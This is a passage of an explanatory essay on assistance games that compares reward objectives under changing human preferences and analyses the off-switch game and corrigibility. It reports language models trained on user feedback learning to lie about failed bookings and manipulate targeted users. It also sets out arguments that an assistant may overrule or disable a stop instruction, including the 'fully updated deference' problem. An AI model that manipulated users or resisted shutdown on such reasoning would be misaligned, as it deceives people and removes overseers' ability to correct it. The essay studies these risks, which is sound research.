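| Final reward | Sum of R_{θ_H}(step t) | Converts him even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Sum of R_{θ_0}(step t) | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Sum of n_t(θ) × R_θ(step t), over all steps and all θ | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Sum of R_{θ_t}(step t), using only policies that don't influence him | Leaves him alone |
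| Myopic reward | R_{θ_t}(step t), one step at a time | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | Sum of R_{θ_c}(step t) | Depends on the choice of θ_c |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | No sum: every θ must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Leaves him alone |

Most of the last column looks reassuring, but each of these objectives goes wrong in some other case.

**Real-time reward** is the sum given earlier for a game with changing preferences. It is appealing because the person judges each moment by the preferences she has while living through it. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to this objective, because a click reflects what the user wants when she clicks.

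If Bob's assistant shows him conspiracy theories throughout, he scores the first step at −100 and every later one at 100. Over H steps this comes to

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200,

compared with 10H for doing nothing. For two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the assistant leaves him alone. For three steps they are 100 and 30, and from then on the best policy converts him at once and keeps him converted.

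A defender of real-time reward may reply that original Bob has given the first video the wrong score. If he knew that it would make him a believer for the other nine steps, he would rate it far below −100. To keep the assistant away from it over H steps, he would have to rate it below 100 − 90H, which is −800 for ten steps. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores, original Bob could lower his again, and nothing in the model would stop them from continuing.

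The objective can also change someone against the wishes of both her earlier and her later self. Carroll and colleagues give the following case.

| | Original person | Changed person |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant does nothing | 5 | 25 |
| Assistant influences her | 0 | 20 |

Both versions of the person prefer the assistant to do nothing, by 5 points a step, so it is clear what the assistant should do. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, but influencing her twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the assistant influences her. A hedonist might accept this result because the changed person enjoys everything more. That defence needs a common scale for the two states of mind, which is missing here, as it was for Aneri's two selves. If the changed person only uses bigger numbers, the assistant has gone against her preference twice without making her better off.

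Under **final reward**, the person judges the whole history at the end, when she has presumably thought more about what she wants. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback similar, because raters judge an answer after reading it. This objective gives the assistant even more reason to influence people, since their initial preferences don't count at all. Bob approves of his conversion once he has been converted, so the assistant earns a higher reward by converting him, even if there is only one step.

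**Initial reward** avoids this by ignoring all later preferences. An assistant that gains nothing from new preferences should have no reason to create them, but it may still have a reason to prevent them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns what he wants, its best policy under this reward is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to pull him back if he loses interest. In the *Overcooked* kitchen, where handling onions makes the player like onions, an assistant that serves her initial preference for plates would stop her from picking up her first onion. Asking the person again from time to time doesn't necessarily help, because someone whose preferences the assistant has preserved will confirm them.

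Maximising a person's initial reward can also lead them to lose the preference that reward is based on. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue it on his own, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates each step at −10. An assistant that maximises his initial reward gets him to write and keeps him writing, because it evaluates every step by his original ambition. Maximising his final reward is no better for him. The best policy then is to keep him writing until the last step and let him stop, so that his old ambition returns and all the earlier writing counts as good by his final preferences.

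**Natural shifts reward** scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the assistant. A child's assistant would therefore not hold her to what she wanted at six as she grew up. But Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry without the assistant, so under this objective the assistant would also make him a poet. The assistant also gets no credit for helping someone develop better than she would have alone, as a good teacher might.

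**Constrained real-time reward** allows only policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the assistant. This rules out influence by definition, along with most of what an assistant could do. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only policy left.

### Planning less far ahead

**Myopic reward** has the assistant consider only the current step. This would be the obvious remedy if influencing a person's preferences raised reward only in the long run, and a theorem by Carroll and colleagues at first seems to support it. Suppose that a person can have only two preferences, that everything happens predictably, and that one particular action permanently changes the first preference into the second. Suppose also that the average reward per step she can get after the change, judged by her new preference, is even slightly higher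 than the best average she can get without the change, judged by her original preference. Then every policy that maximises real-time reward will change her preference once the horizon is long enough.

This happens because the assistant takes the loss from changing her once and collects the gain at every later step. Suppose the assistant has to nag Mira for a week to turn her into a coffee enthusiast. The nagging makes each evening that week 2 points worse for her, and her new taste makes each evening afterwards 0.1 points better. The assistant loses 14 points in the first week and makes them up over the next 140 evenings. Discounting can prevent this in the same way as a short horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, all the later gains together are worth less than 10 points, which is too little to make up for the nagging.

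But some kinds of influence increase reward immediately. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait gives a user a higher reward now but leaves her disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that maximizes only the next step's reward chooses the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead accounts for the disillusionment and chooses ordinary news. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon might also allow the system to learn to make people addicted, which takes too many steps for a system with a short horizon to learn.

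As the horizon grows, the same kind of influence can become optimal and then stop being optimal. In a case that Carroll and colleagues construct, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing her gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9 in the third, and 1 less in each step after that. With a horizon of one step, the assistant cannot influence her. From two to five steps, influence is possible but not optimal. It is optimal from six to fifteen steps, and no longer optimal from sixteen steps on. A designer would have to know all these numbers to choose a safe horizon, and a horizon that is safe for one kind of influence may be unsafe for another.

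It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender that always picks the video it predicts will be followed by the longest viewing session looks myopic, because it makes one choice at a time. But each time its developers retrain it on the sessions its own choices produced, its predictions take better account of the videos it will recommend later. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session.

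### Language models that learned to influence users

An influence incentive concerns the best policies under an objective, but ordinary training might never find those policies. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) names reinforcement learning from human feedback as one way language models could come to manipulate people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training models to win approval from simulated users.

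The experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved well in almost all of the settings before this training. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful. When a booking failed, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. With users who were undecided about something harmful, it learned to leave out the bad consequences, and many more of them went ahead. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

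In the therapy conversations, the model learned to recognise the users who rewarded harmful answers, even when they were only 2 per cent of the total, and gave harmful answers only to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of it. Removing conversations that a second model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from lying, but it then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

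These results show that ordinary training can find such policies quickly when the feedback rewards them. They do not show how often real feedback rewards them, since Williams and colleagues simulated their users and designed them to reward bad answers. Only some of the behaviour resembles Bob's conversion. The users who wanted encouragement already had the harmful wish, and the booking customers acquired a false belief rather than a new preference. The undecided users are the closest match, because those who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the model more highly, but Williams and colleagues describe this setup as unrealistic. They also did not test the theorem about long horizons. Most of the conversations lasted one or two turns, and when they tried up to ten, training was too unstable to produce much more harm.

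### Choosing the judge in advance

**Privileged reward** uses a single preference θ_c to score every step, whatever the person wants at the time. The standard assistance game does the same with its fixed θ. If θ_c describes what is good for the person, privileged reward is the welfare reading, written in the notation of changing preferences. Under this objective, θ_c can be a preference she never holds.

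The welfare reading therefore avoids normative ambiguity, since if only θ_c counts, a policy that is best by θ_c is best overall. But this works only because the designer chose θ_c as the standard before the game began, and that choice has to come from a theory of what is good for people.

Carroll and colleagues show that it can't come from the structure of the problem. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while her AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge gives her energy, and energetic Diana scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. The scores, and the way they change, are the same as in Bob's case. Yet many people who would side with original Bob would also side with energetic Diana. A rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike, either changing Bob's preferences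 or leaving Diana tired.

Telling the two cases apart takes knowledge about conspiracy theories and exercise that the model leaves out. A designer could add it, but for an assistant that deals with every part of someone's life, she would have to anticipate a great many such cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences can't be the target for such a broad assistant, because they change and depend on context. They propose that it instead meet the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by the people it affects. Such standards could treat Bob and Diana differently. The people negotiating them would still have to decide what a good assistant does for someone whose wishes change, though they may be better placed to do so than the designer.

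Once the designer has chosen θ_c, the assistant may still have reason to change the person. Suppose θ_c is Derek's ambition. The assistant then makes him a poet, which destroys the ambition it is serving. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. If θ_c is his original preference, this outcome scores 0, compared with −1 for leaving him as he was. By his new preference, it scores −5, now that he is anxious and still short of his new target.

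Charlie's case shows the problem with a θ_c that depends only on how much he drinks. A plausible welfare function would also count his anxiety. If it subtracted 3 points for the anxiety and 1 for each missing unit of water, making him anxious would score −3 and leaving him alone −1, so the assistant would leave him alone. The model can't express such a function directly, because its reward functions score actions and events in the world but not changes in state of mind. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation. A designer who adopts the welfare reading has good reason to remove it by including Charlie's state of mind in the state of the world.

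Derek's case is harder to dismiss. If a life spent writing poetry is good for him, a sound welfare function may recommend it even though he hates it. Someone who accepts the welfare reading should also want some influence incentives to remain. If smoking is bad for Mira, an assistant that serves her welfare has a reason to help her stop wanting cigarettes, and few people would call that a fault. So the finding that privileged reward can favour changing people does not refute the welfare reading. But it shows that fixing θ does not prevent an assistant from changing people, and whether those changes are desirable depends on whether θ_c is right.

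In an actual assistance game, the assistant is uncertain about θ, so Derek's misery counts as evidence. It can't override his welfare, but it can make the assistant doubt that poetry was part of it. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the designer has already supplied θ_c, so Derek's complaints make no difference.

### Giving every preference a veto

The last objective, **Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability**, is meant to avoid choosing which of the person's possible preferences should be used to evaluate a policy. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every preference the person could reach. Among these policies, the assistant picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other scores higher under one preference without scoring lower under another. Scores never have to be compared across preferences, because both conditions only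 compare policies under the same preference.

It works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher each prefer their own career, but both agree that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. Original Bob rates showing any conspiracy theories below doing nothing, so the assistant does nothing. The assistant also does nothing for Diana, because tired Diana objects.

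The more preferences a person could come to have, the stricter the rule becomes. If Mira could reach even one state of mind, however unlikely, in which she would rather be left alone than have any help with drinks, the assistant may never make her a drink. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice, since inaction always satisfies it. This is slightly too strong, because inaction always passes the first test but fails the second in Taylor's case. The practical worry is still fair, since the rule leads to inaction in most of Carroll and colleagues' own examples.

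The rule can also permit too much. It allows the assistant to make Charlie anxious, because he rates two units of water above one whether he aims for two, three or four, so none of his possible selves objects. Yet his score falls from −1 to −5. The anxiety comes with the new preference, and no self compares being anxious with being calm. Unanimity among selves therefore protects a person only from harms that at least one of those selves can express.

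### A welfare target with limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran build on the dynamic-reward model and draw on both readings. The assistant tries to maximise an estimate of the person's true well-being over the whole history, which includes her flourishing as well as the satisfaction of her preferences. Nobody can observe this well-being directly. Because the estimate may be wrong, they also restrict how the assistant may affect her preferences and beliefs while pursuing it.

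One restriction limits influence. At each step t, let D_t be the distance between the person's average preference under the assistant's policy and her average preference under some baseline policy. Then the policy must satisfy

D_t ≤ δ at every step, and D_0 + D_1 + … + D_T ≤ B,

where δ limits how far the assistant may move her by any one time and B limits the total.

Suppose the two versions of Bob are a distance of 1 apart, the baseline is doing nothing, and the assistant estimates his well-being by adding up his real-time scores. Converting him takes one step, so converting him and keeping him converted for n steps scores −100 + 100n. Leaving him alone for the same n + 1 steps scores 10(n + 1), so converting him scores higher whenever n is at least 2. A total budget of B = 1 prevents the conversion, but B = 3 allows the assistant to keep him converted for the last three steps.

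The limit δ is weaker than it looks, because D_t compares averages. With δ = 0.1, the assistant is not allowed to convert Bob with certainty, but it is allowed to convert him with a probability of one in ten. If a designer applied the same measure to a whole population, a model that manipulated 2 per cent of its users would barely change the average. Limiting the change in each possible history separately would be safer.

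Another restriction requires that the person, looking back from the end, should not regret too much of what happened. This has the same weakness as final reward, since converted Bob regrets nothing. A further condition protects him by requiring that the assistant not be expected to increase the factual errors in the beliefs that shape his preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to him breaks this rule, whatever he later thinks of it. Diana's trainer can nudge her without telling her anything false, so the condition can permit the nudge while ruling out Bob's conversion, a distinction most people would also make.

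Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch, without an algorithm or experiments, and they leave the baseline and the size of every limit to the designer. They note that a baseline of doing nothing suits cases where the danger is manipulation, but not cases where the person is already addicted, and that the right comparison for a teaching system may be a human tutor. The condition on beliefs also doesn't protect a person's tastes. An assistant could turn Mira from tea to coffee over a year without telling her anything false, and she might be content with the result. Only the limit on influence could prevent this, and the designer has to decide how much influence is too much.

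## When the assistant should defer to the person

The assistant has started grinding coffee at nine in the evening, and Mira tells it to stop. If the hidden reward is her momentary preference, her instruction is close to a direct report of it. She doesn't want coffee now, so the assistant should stop. If the hidden reward is her welfare, the instruction is only evidence about what is good for her. She may have remembered how badly she sleeps, or the noise may be annoying her, and the assistant has to judge which is more likely before it knows whether stopping is good for her.

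An assistant that weighs an instruction in this way may overrule it. Whether it has reason to depends on how uncertain it is about θ and how often the person is wrong about θ. Both differ depending on whether θ stands for welfare or momentary preference.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to one decision. The assistant is considering an action that is worth U to the person, and it doesn't know U. It has three options:

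1. It can act at once and leave her no chance to stop it, which gives both players U.
2. It can switch itself off, which gives both players 0.
3. It can announce the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

Suppose U is +3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0. If the person knows U and never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8, because she blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

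An assistant that took its goal as given would have a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't make coffee while it is off. In this game, the assistant has a reason to leave the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person who never errs is at least as good as acting without asking or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good.

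Real people make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 3 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 2 × e = 1.8 − 2.6e.

This falls below 1.0 once e exceeds 0.8/2.6, or about 31 per cent. More generally, let G be the probability that the action is good times what it would gain, and L the probability that it is bad times what it would lose. If G is larger than L, the assistant should wait only as long as

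e < L / (G + L).

A single error rate is crude because it treats serious and minor mistakes as equally likely. The Boltzmann model makes serious mistakes rarer by having the person allow the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). With β = 1, she allows the good action 95 per cent of the time and the bad one 12 per cent, so waiting is worth 1.62. Waiting stops being worthwhile when β falls to about 0.3.

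Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for an assistant whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

σ² × (average slope of her permission curve) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the assistant's best guess).

The permission curve shows how likely the person is to allow an action, given its value U. The second term is what the assistant would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term makes up for this loss if the assistant is unsure enough about U and her decisions depend strongly enough on U.

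### How often the person is wrong

If θ_t is what Mira wants now, she can still press the wrong button or speak before she has thought. If this happens 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 1.67, compared with 1.0 for acting at once. If θ is her welfare, she also has to work out what the coffee will do to her night and how much that matters. That gives her more ways to be wrong, and many people take snacks they turned down a week earlier. With an error rate of 35 per cent, waiting is worth only 0.89. The real rate is hard to determine, because counting someone's mistakes about her welfare requires already knowing what is good for her.

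But cravings mostly cause one kind of mistake, which is failing to stop something harmful. Let f be the probability that she stops a good action and m the probability that she lets a bad one through. Waiting is then worth

1.8 × (1 − f) − 0.8 × m.

Suppose she craves coffee so much that she allows a harmful cup 70 per cent of the time and stops a harmless one only 5 per cent of the time. Waiting is still worth 1.15. So the assistant can have good reason to obey when she says "stop", even if she says "go ahead" far too often, because her poor self-control is more reason to doubt her permission than her objections.

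The case is different for things that are unpleasant but good for her, such as the nudge to exercise that Diana rejects when she is tired. If she blocks half of the beneficial actions and all of the harmful ones, waiting is worth 0.9, compared with 1.0 for acting without asking, so an assistant that serves her welfare goes ahead. Her answer must also depend on U for waiting to be the best option. If she says yes on 80 per cent of evenings whatever the coffee will do to her, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8, and it is never the best option, however uncertain the assistant is.

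The momentary-preference reading doesn't always imply that the assistant should obey either. If the assistant adds up what Mira wants at every moment of the night, her wishes at two in the morning count against the coffee she asks for at nine. The assistant may also gain by changing what she will ask for, which is the influence incentive described in the previous section. "Do as she says" follows only if the assistant judges each instruction by what she wants when she gives it.

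### The toddler in the car

Someone who accepts the welfare reading can reply that a good assistant should sometimes refuse to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on her own. Offering her an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car can be almost certain that driving on is good for her and she is in no position to judge. If driving on is worth +3 with probability 0.99 and −2 with probability 0.01, the car should wait for her decision only if she is wrong less than 0.7 per cent of the time.

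Parents face the same problem when a small child in a rage wishes them dead, since granting the wish would not serve her interests. On this view, whether an assistant is at fault for refusing to shut down depends on whether shutting down would have been good for the person.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the argument a mathematical form. In its model, the person gives an order at each step, and the assistant follows it or does something else. An assistant that infers θ correctly from her orders and acts on its best estimate does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The best assistant is perfectly obedient only if the person never errs. The more mistakes she makes, the more the assistant can eventually gain by disobeying, but it takes longer to achieve that gain because her orders are noisier evidence of θ.

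This establishes that obeying someone is not always the same as serving her interests. It is much weaker as a defence of any actual assistant. The toddler case is persuasive because we already know that the adults are right about the road. Mira is an adult in her own kitchen, and an assistant that was confidently mistaken about her would do the same calculation and get the same result as one that was right.

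### When the assistant's model is wrong

Milli and colleagues simulated assistants that had the wrong list of things the person cares about. The person chose among ten actions and cared about ten features of them. An assistant that left out some of these features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that always followed orders. An assistant whose list included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct list, and still did better in the long run than one that always followed orders.

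Features missing from an assistant's model can cause it to disobey. Suppose Mira can have no coffee, a half-strength cup or a full-strength cup. Her assistant's Θ contains a single number for how much she likes coffee, and the value of a cup is that number times its strength. If the number is positive, a full-strength cup is best, and if it is negative, no coffee is best. Half-strength is never the only best choice, so an assistant that acts on its estimate has no reason to make it, however often she orders it. She may want the taste without losing sleep, but the model leaves out her sleep. The welfare reading is more prone to this error because its Θ has to cover much more of her life.

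Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards obedience until the models improve. One way is to estimate θ by maximum likelihood, which ignores the prior and picks the θ that makes the person's orders most probable. An assistant that does this follows her first order whenever any other assistant that acts on an estimate of θ would. Its actions also don't depend on how noisy it assumes her orders to be.

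This leads to a test for missing features. The assistant obeys the first few orders, perhaps ten, and works out what it would have done based on each order alone. If these actions often differ from the ones ordered, its model is probably missing something, and the assistant keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were.

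Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a different fault can pass the test. Suppose the assistant can't tell decaffeinated coffee from ordinary coffee. Mira orders decaffeinated every evening, the assistant records "coffee", and its model predicts her orders perfectly. After the trial period, it makes her ordinary coffee every night. If it confused stopping with some other action, it could likewise ignore her instructions to stop.

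Carey's main example is a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, a safe one is worth 1, and only the person knows which value the risky action has. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, which makes the assistant compute 54 instead of −50. The faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever the person orders. In 5 per cent of games the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other games are worth at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever she does.

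Adding a stop button doesn't help if the assistant decides whether to respond to it, because both values it computes for the risky path are positive. If a separate mechanism forces it to stop, the person can order the safe action first and press the button if the assistant disobeys. She then gets 1 when the assistant works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty assistant will, if it can, avoid situations in which the button works. Giving it a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, since a sound assistant would then shut down too. Carey wants a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, and an assistant that has no incentive to remove it.

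*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates shutdown from the rest of the assistant's goal. It proves that maximising a single reward can't satisfy a standard list of five conditions for accepting correction in every environment where an AI system can tamper with its own reward or shut down. It therefore uses several rewards in strict order of priority, with the safety rewards ahead of the task reward.

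If a designer does this, the choice between welfare and momentary preference affects only the task, and in either case the assistant obeys an instruction to stop. It also obeys mistaken instructions, so the designer has to decide who may give instructions. In the toddler's car, that would presumably be a parent.

### Once the assistant has learned enough

Even with a correct model, the off-switch argument weakens as the assistant learns. The table uses the same values of +3 and −2, for a person who is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

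| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.67 | 31% |
| 85% | 2.25 | 2.41 | 10.5% |
| 95% | 2.75 | 2.70 | 3.4% |
| 99% | 2.95 | 2.82 | 0.7% |

An assistant with no uncertainty should never defer to a person who makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms this in its own version of the game.

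Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to the approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

1. The assistant defers because the person knows something about θ that it doesn't.
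2. It can learn this from her behaviour and from other evidence.
3. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.
4. A capable assistant can foresee this, so it may prefer to avoid being switched off now and act on what it learns later.

The fourth step doesn't require the assistant to be certain. In the original example, waiting for someone who is wrong 5 per cent of the time is worth 1.67. If the assistant could disable the switch, find out U in some other way that reduced its reward by c, and then decide correctly, it would get 1.8 − c, which is better than waiting whenever c is below 0.13. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information about U.

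If θ is Mira's welfare, evidence about it accumulates for years, and the assistant moves steadily down the table. If θ_t is instead tonight's want, with a 10 per cent chance of changing each night, the assistant's forecast cannot exceed the 85 per cent calculated earlier, however long it has known her. It stays in the second row, where asking is worthwhile as long as she is wrong less than about one time in ten. A changing preference thus preserves the assistant's reason to ask, to an extent that depends on how fast her wants change and what else the assistant can observe. An assistant that could read her mood from her voice might hardly need to ask.

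Defenders of assistance games reply that fully updated deference is a problem only if the assistant has learned the wrong thing. If it has learned what is good for Mira, she is better off if it carries on than if it is switched off. If it hasn't, they argue, designers should fix its prior or its model of her behaviour. This is correct, but people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the designers got something wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that observing more of her behaviour need not reveal the error.

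A designer could instead keep the assistant uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the assistant is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it more uncertain gives it a stronger incentive to wait but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and this loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily an analytical tool. He did not think that building the systems of the time as solutions to these games would meaningfully reduce existential risk, because inference methods could not yet track uncertainty about goals well enough for systems that advanced.

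### When listening is not obeying

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make asking worse than acting without asking. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. He believes the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 on average if her answer is always right, and 40.5 − 41ε if it is misleading with probability ε. Once ε passes about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better on average to book without asking. Alice might lie, deceive herself or be misheard, so a rate this high is plausible.

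Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring, which the off-switch game combines. If ε is 2 per cent, deferring to Alice is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40. Rob loses nothing by listening, because it will book the hotel whatever she says. An assistant can therefore have an incentive to consult people without having any incentive to do what they say.

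The assistant may not even have an incentive to consult the person. The theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A designer might reasonably want an assistant that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an assistant sometimes does better by its own standard if it avoids evidence that could mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating also takes too much computation in large problems, so a realistic assistant should allow for errors in its own updating.

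Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably decline to defer when Alice's answers are unreliable, if he starts from a sensible prior. But designers were supposed to be able to rely on deference because they can't write down what people want, and a correct prior over what people want is presumably just as hard to write down. The stakes can also be much higher than in the choice of a hotel. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange, and Rob might be confident enough to go ahead without asking.

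The table helps to show when a designer should make the assistant wait anyway. Suppose the assistant is 99 per cent sure that an action is good, and the person is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the assistant's confidence is justified, acting at once gains 0.13 over waiting. If the true probability is only 60 per cent, acting at once loses 0.67. A designer who thinks there is more than about a 16 per cent chance that the assistant is overconfident in this way should make it wait. The case for waiting becomes stronger as the possible harm grows, which supports Milli and colleagues' advice to err towards obedience.

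Guarantees of obedience tend to need assumptions that fit one reading of the hidden reward better than the other. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together ensure that an assistance-game system follows requests to shut down. Two of them are that the assistant knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for a shutdown when carrying on would be better. Mira comes close to meeting the second of these if "better" means closer to what she wants now, but hardly anyone meets it if "better" means better for their welfare overall.

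The assistant may also know things that the person doesn't. If Mira can't read the label on the coffee tin but the assistant can, she can't tell whether to stop it. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that more communication between the two never lowers the expected reward under the best policies, but that a limited amount can make the assistant defer less. So a designer can't assume that letting them share more information will leave more decisions to the person.

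### Standards for the role

All these calculations make deference depend on the assistant's beliefs about θ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose standards for a good assistant that would base deference on the assistant's role instead. They think learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks, in which people are willing to trade off what they value on a single scale. Even for a system with one job, in their view, the standard should come from that job.

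For Mira's kitchen, such a standard might require the assistant to stop when she tells it to, mention her sleep if she seems to have forgotten it, and never hide the coffee. A machine that dispenses medicine in a hospital could have a stricter standard that requires it to check with a nurse before skipping a dose. Designers can set these standards without deciding whether θ is welfare or momentary preference. More importantly, the standards still apply when the assistant is 99 per cent sure that it knows best.

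The standard itself is hard to write. A rule such as "respect her choices and look after her health" tells the assistant to serve both her momentary preference and her welfare, and these conflict again when she asks for coffee at nine. More specific rules avoid the conflict but can't cover everything a broad assistant might do. People also disagree about how much a good assistant should interfere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda rather than a decisive argument.

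### Keeping goals within reach

An assistant could also try to keep as many goals as possible within the person's reach, without inferring which one she has. Researchers call this empowerment. Vivek Myers and colleagues have proposed methods of this kind, as have Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham.

In a simple version, the assistant scores each situation by the number of outcomes Mira could bring about. With coffee, tea and cocoa in the cupboard and an assistant that stops when told to, she can have any of the three drinks or none, which makes four outcomes, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the assistant throws out the coffee for the sake of her sleep, three outcomes remain, or 1.58 bits. If it ignores her and makes coffee every night, there is only one, or 0 bits. The assistant therefore obeys her when she says "stop" and leaves the coffee where it is, whether or not coffee is good for her.

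If an assistant is scored on how many outcomes a person could reach, its reason to accept her correction doesn't weaken as it learns her tastes. But the score depends on which outcomes the designer counts as different. Ten brands of coffee would add more to it than a first packet of tea, unless the designer counts all the coffees as one drink. The assistant may also gain nothing by giving her the cup she wants, because the score measures what she could have.

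People sometimes want fewer options. The person in Gul and Pesendorfer's model would rather have no cake in the house, and someone who adopts a child gives up many other ways of living. An assistant that only counted options would resist both choices. A designer could count "a home without cake" as one of the goals the person can reach, but would then have to weigh it against the desserts the person could otherwise have tonight.

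That weighing depends on how far ahead the assistant looks. If it counts only what Mira can do this evening, it will keep the coffee within reach. If it counts what she can do over the next thirty years, and a nightly coffee would slowly damage her health, it may have a reason to take the coffee away.
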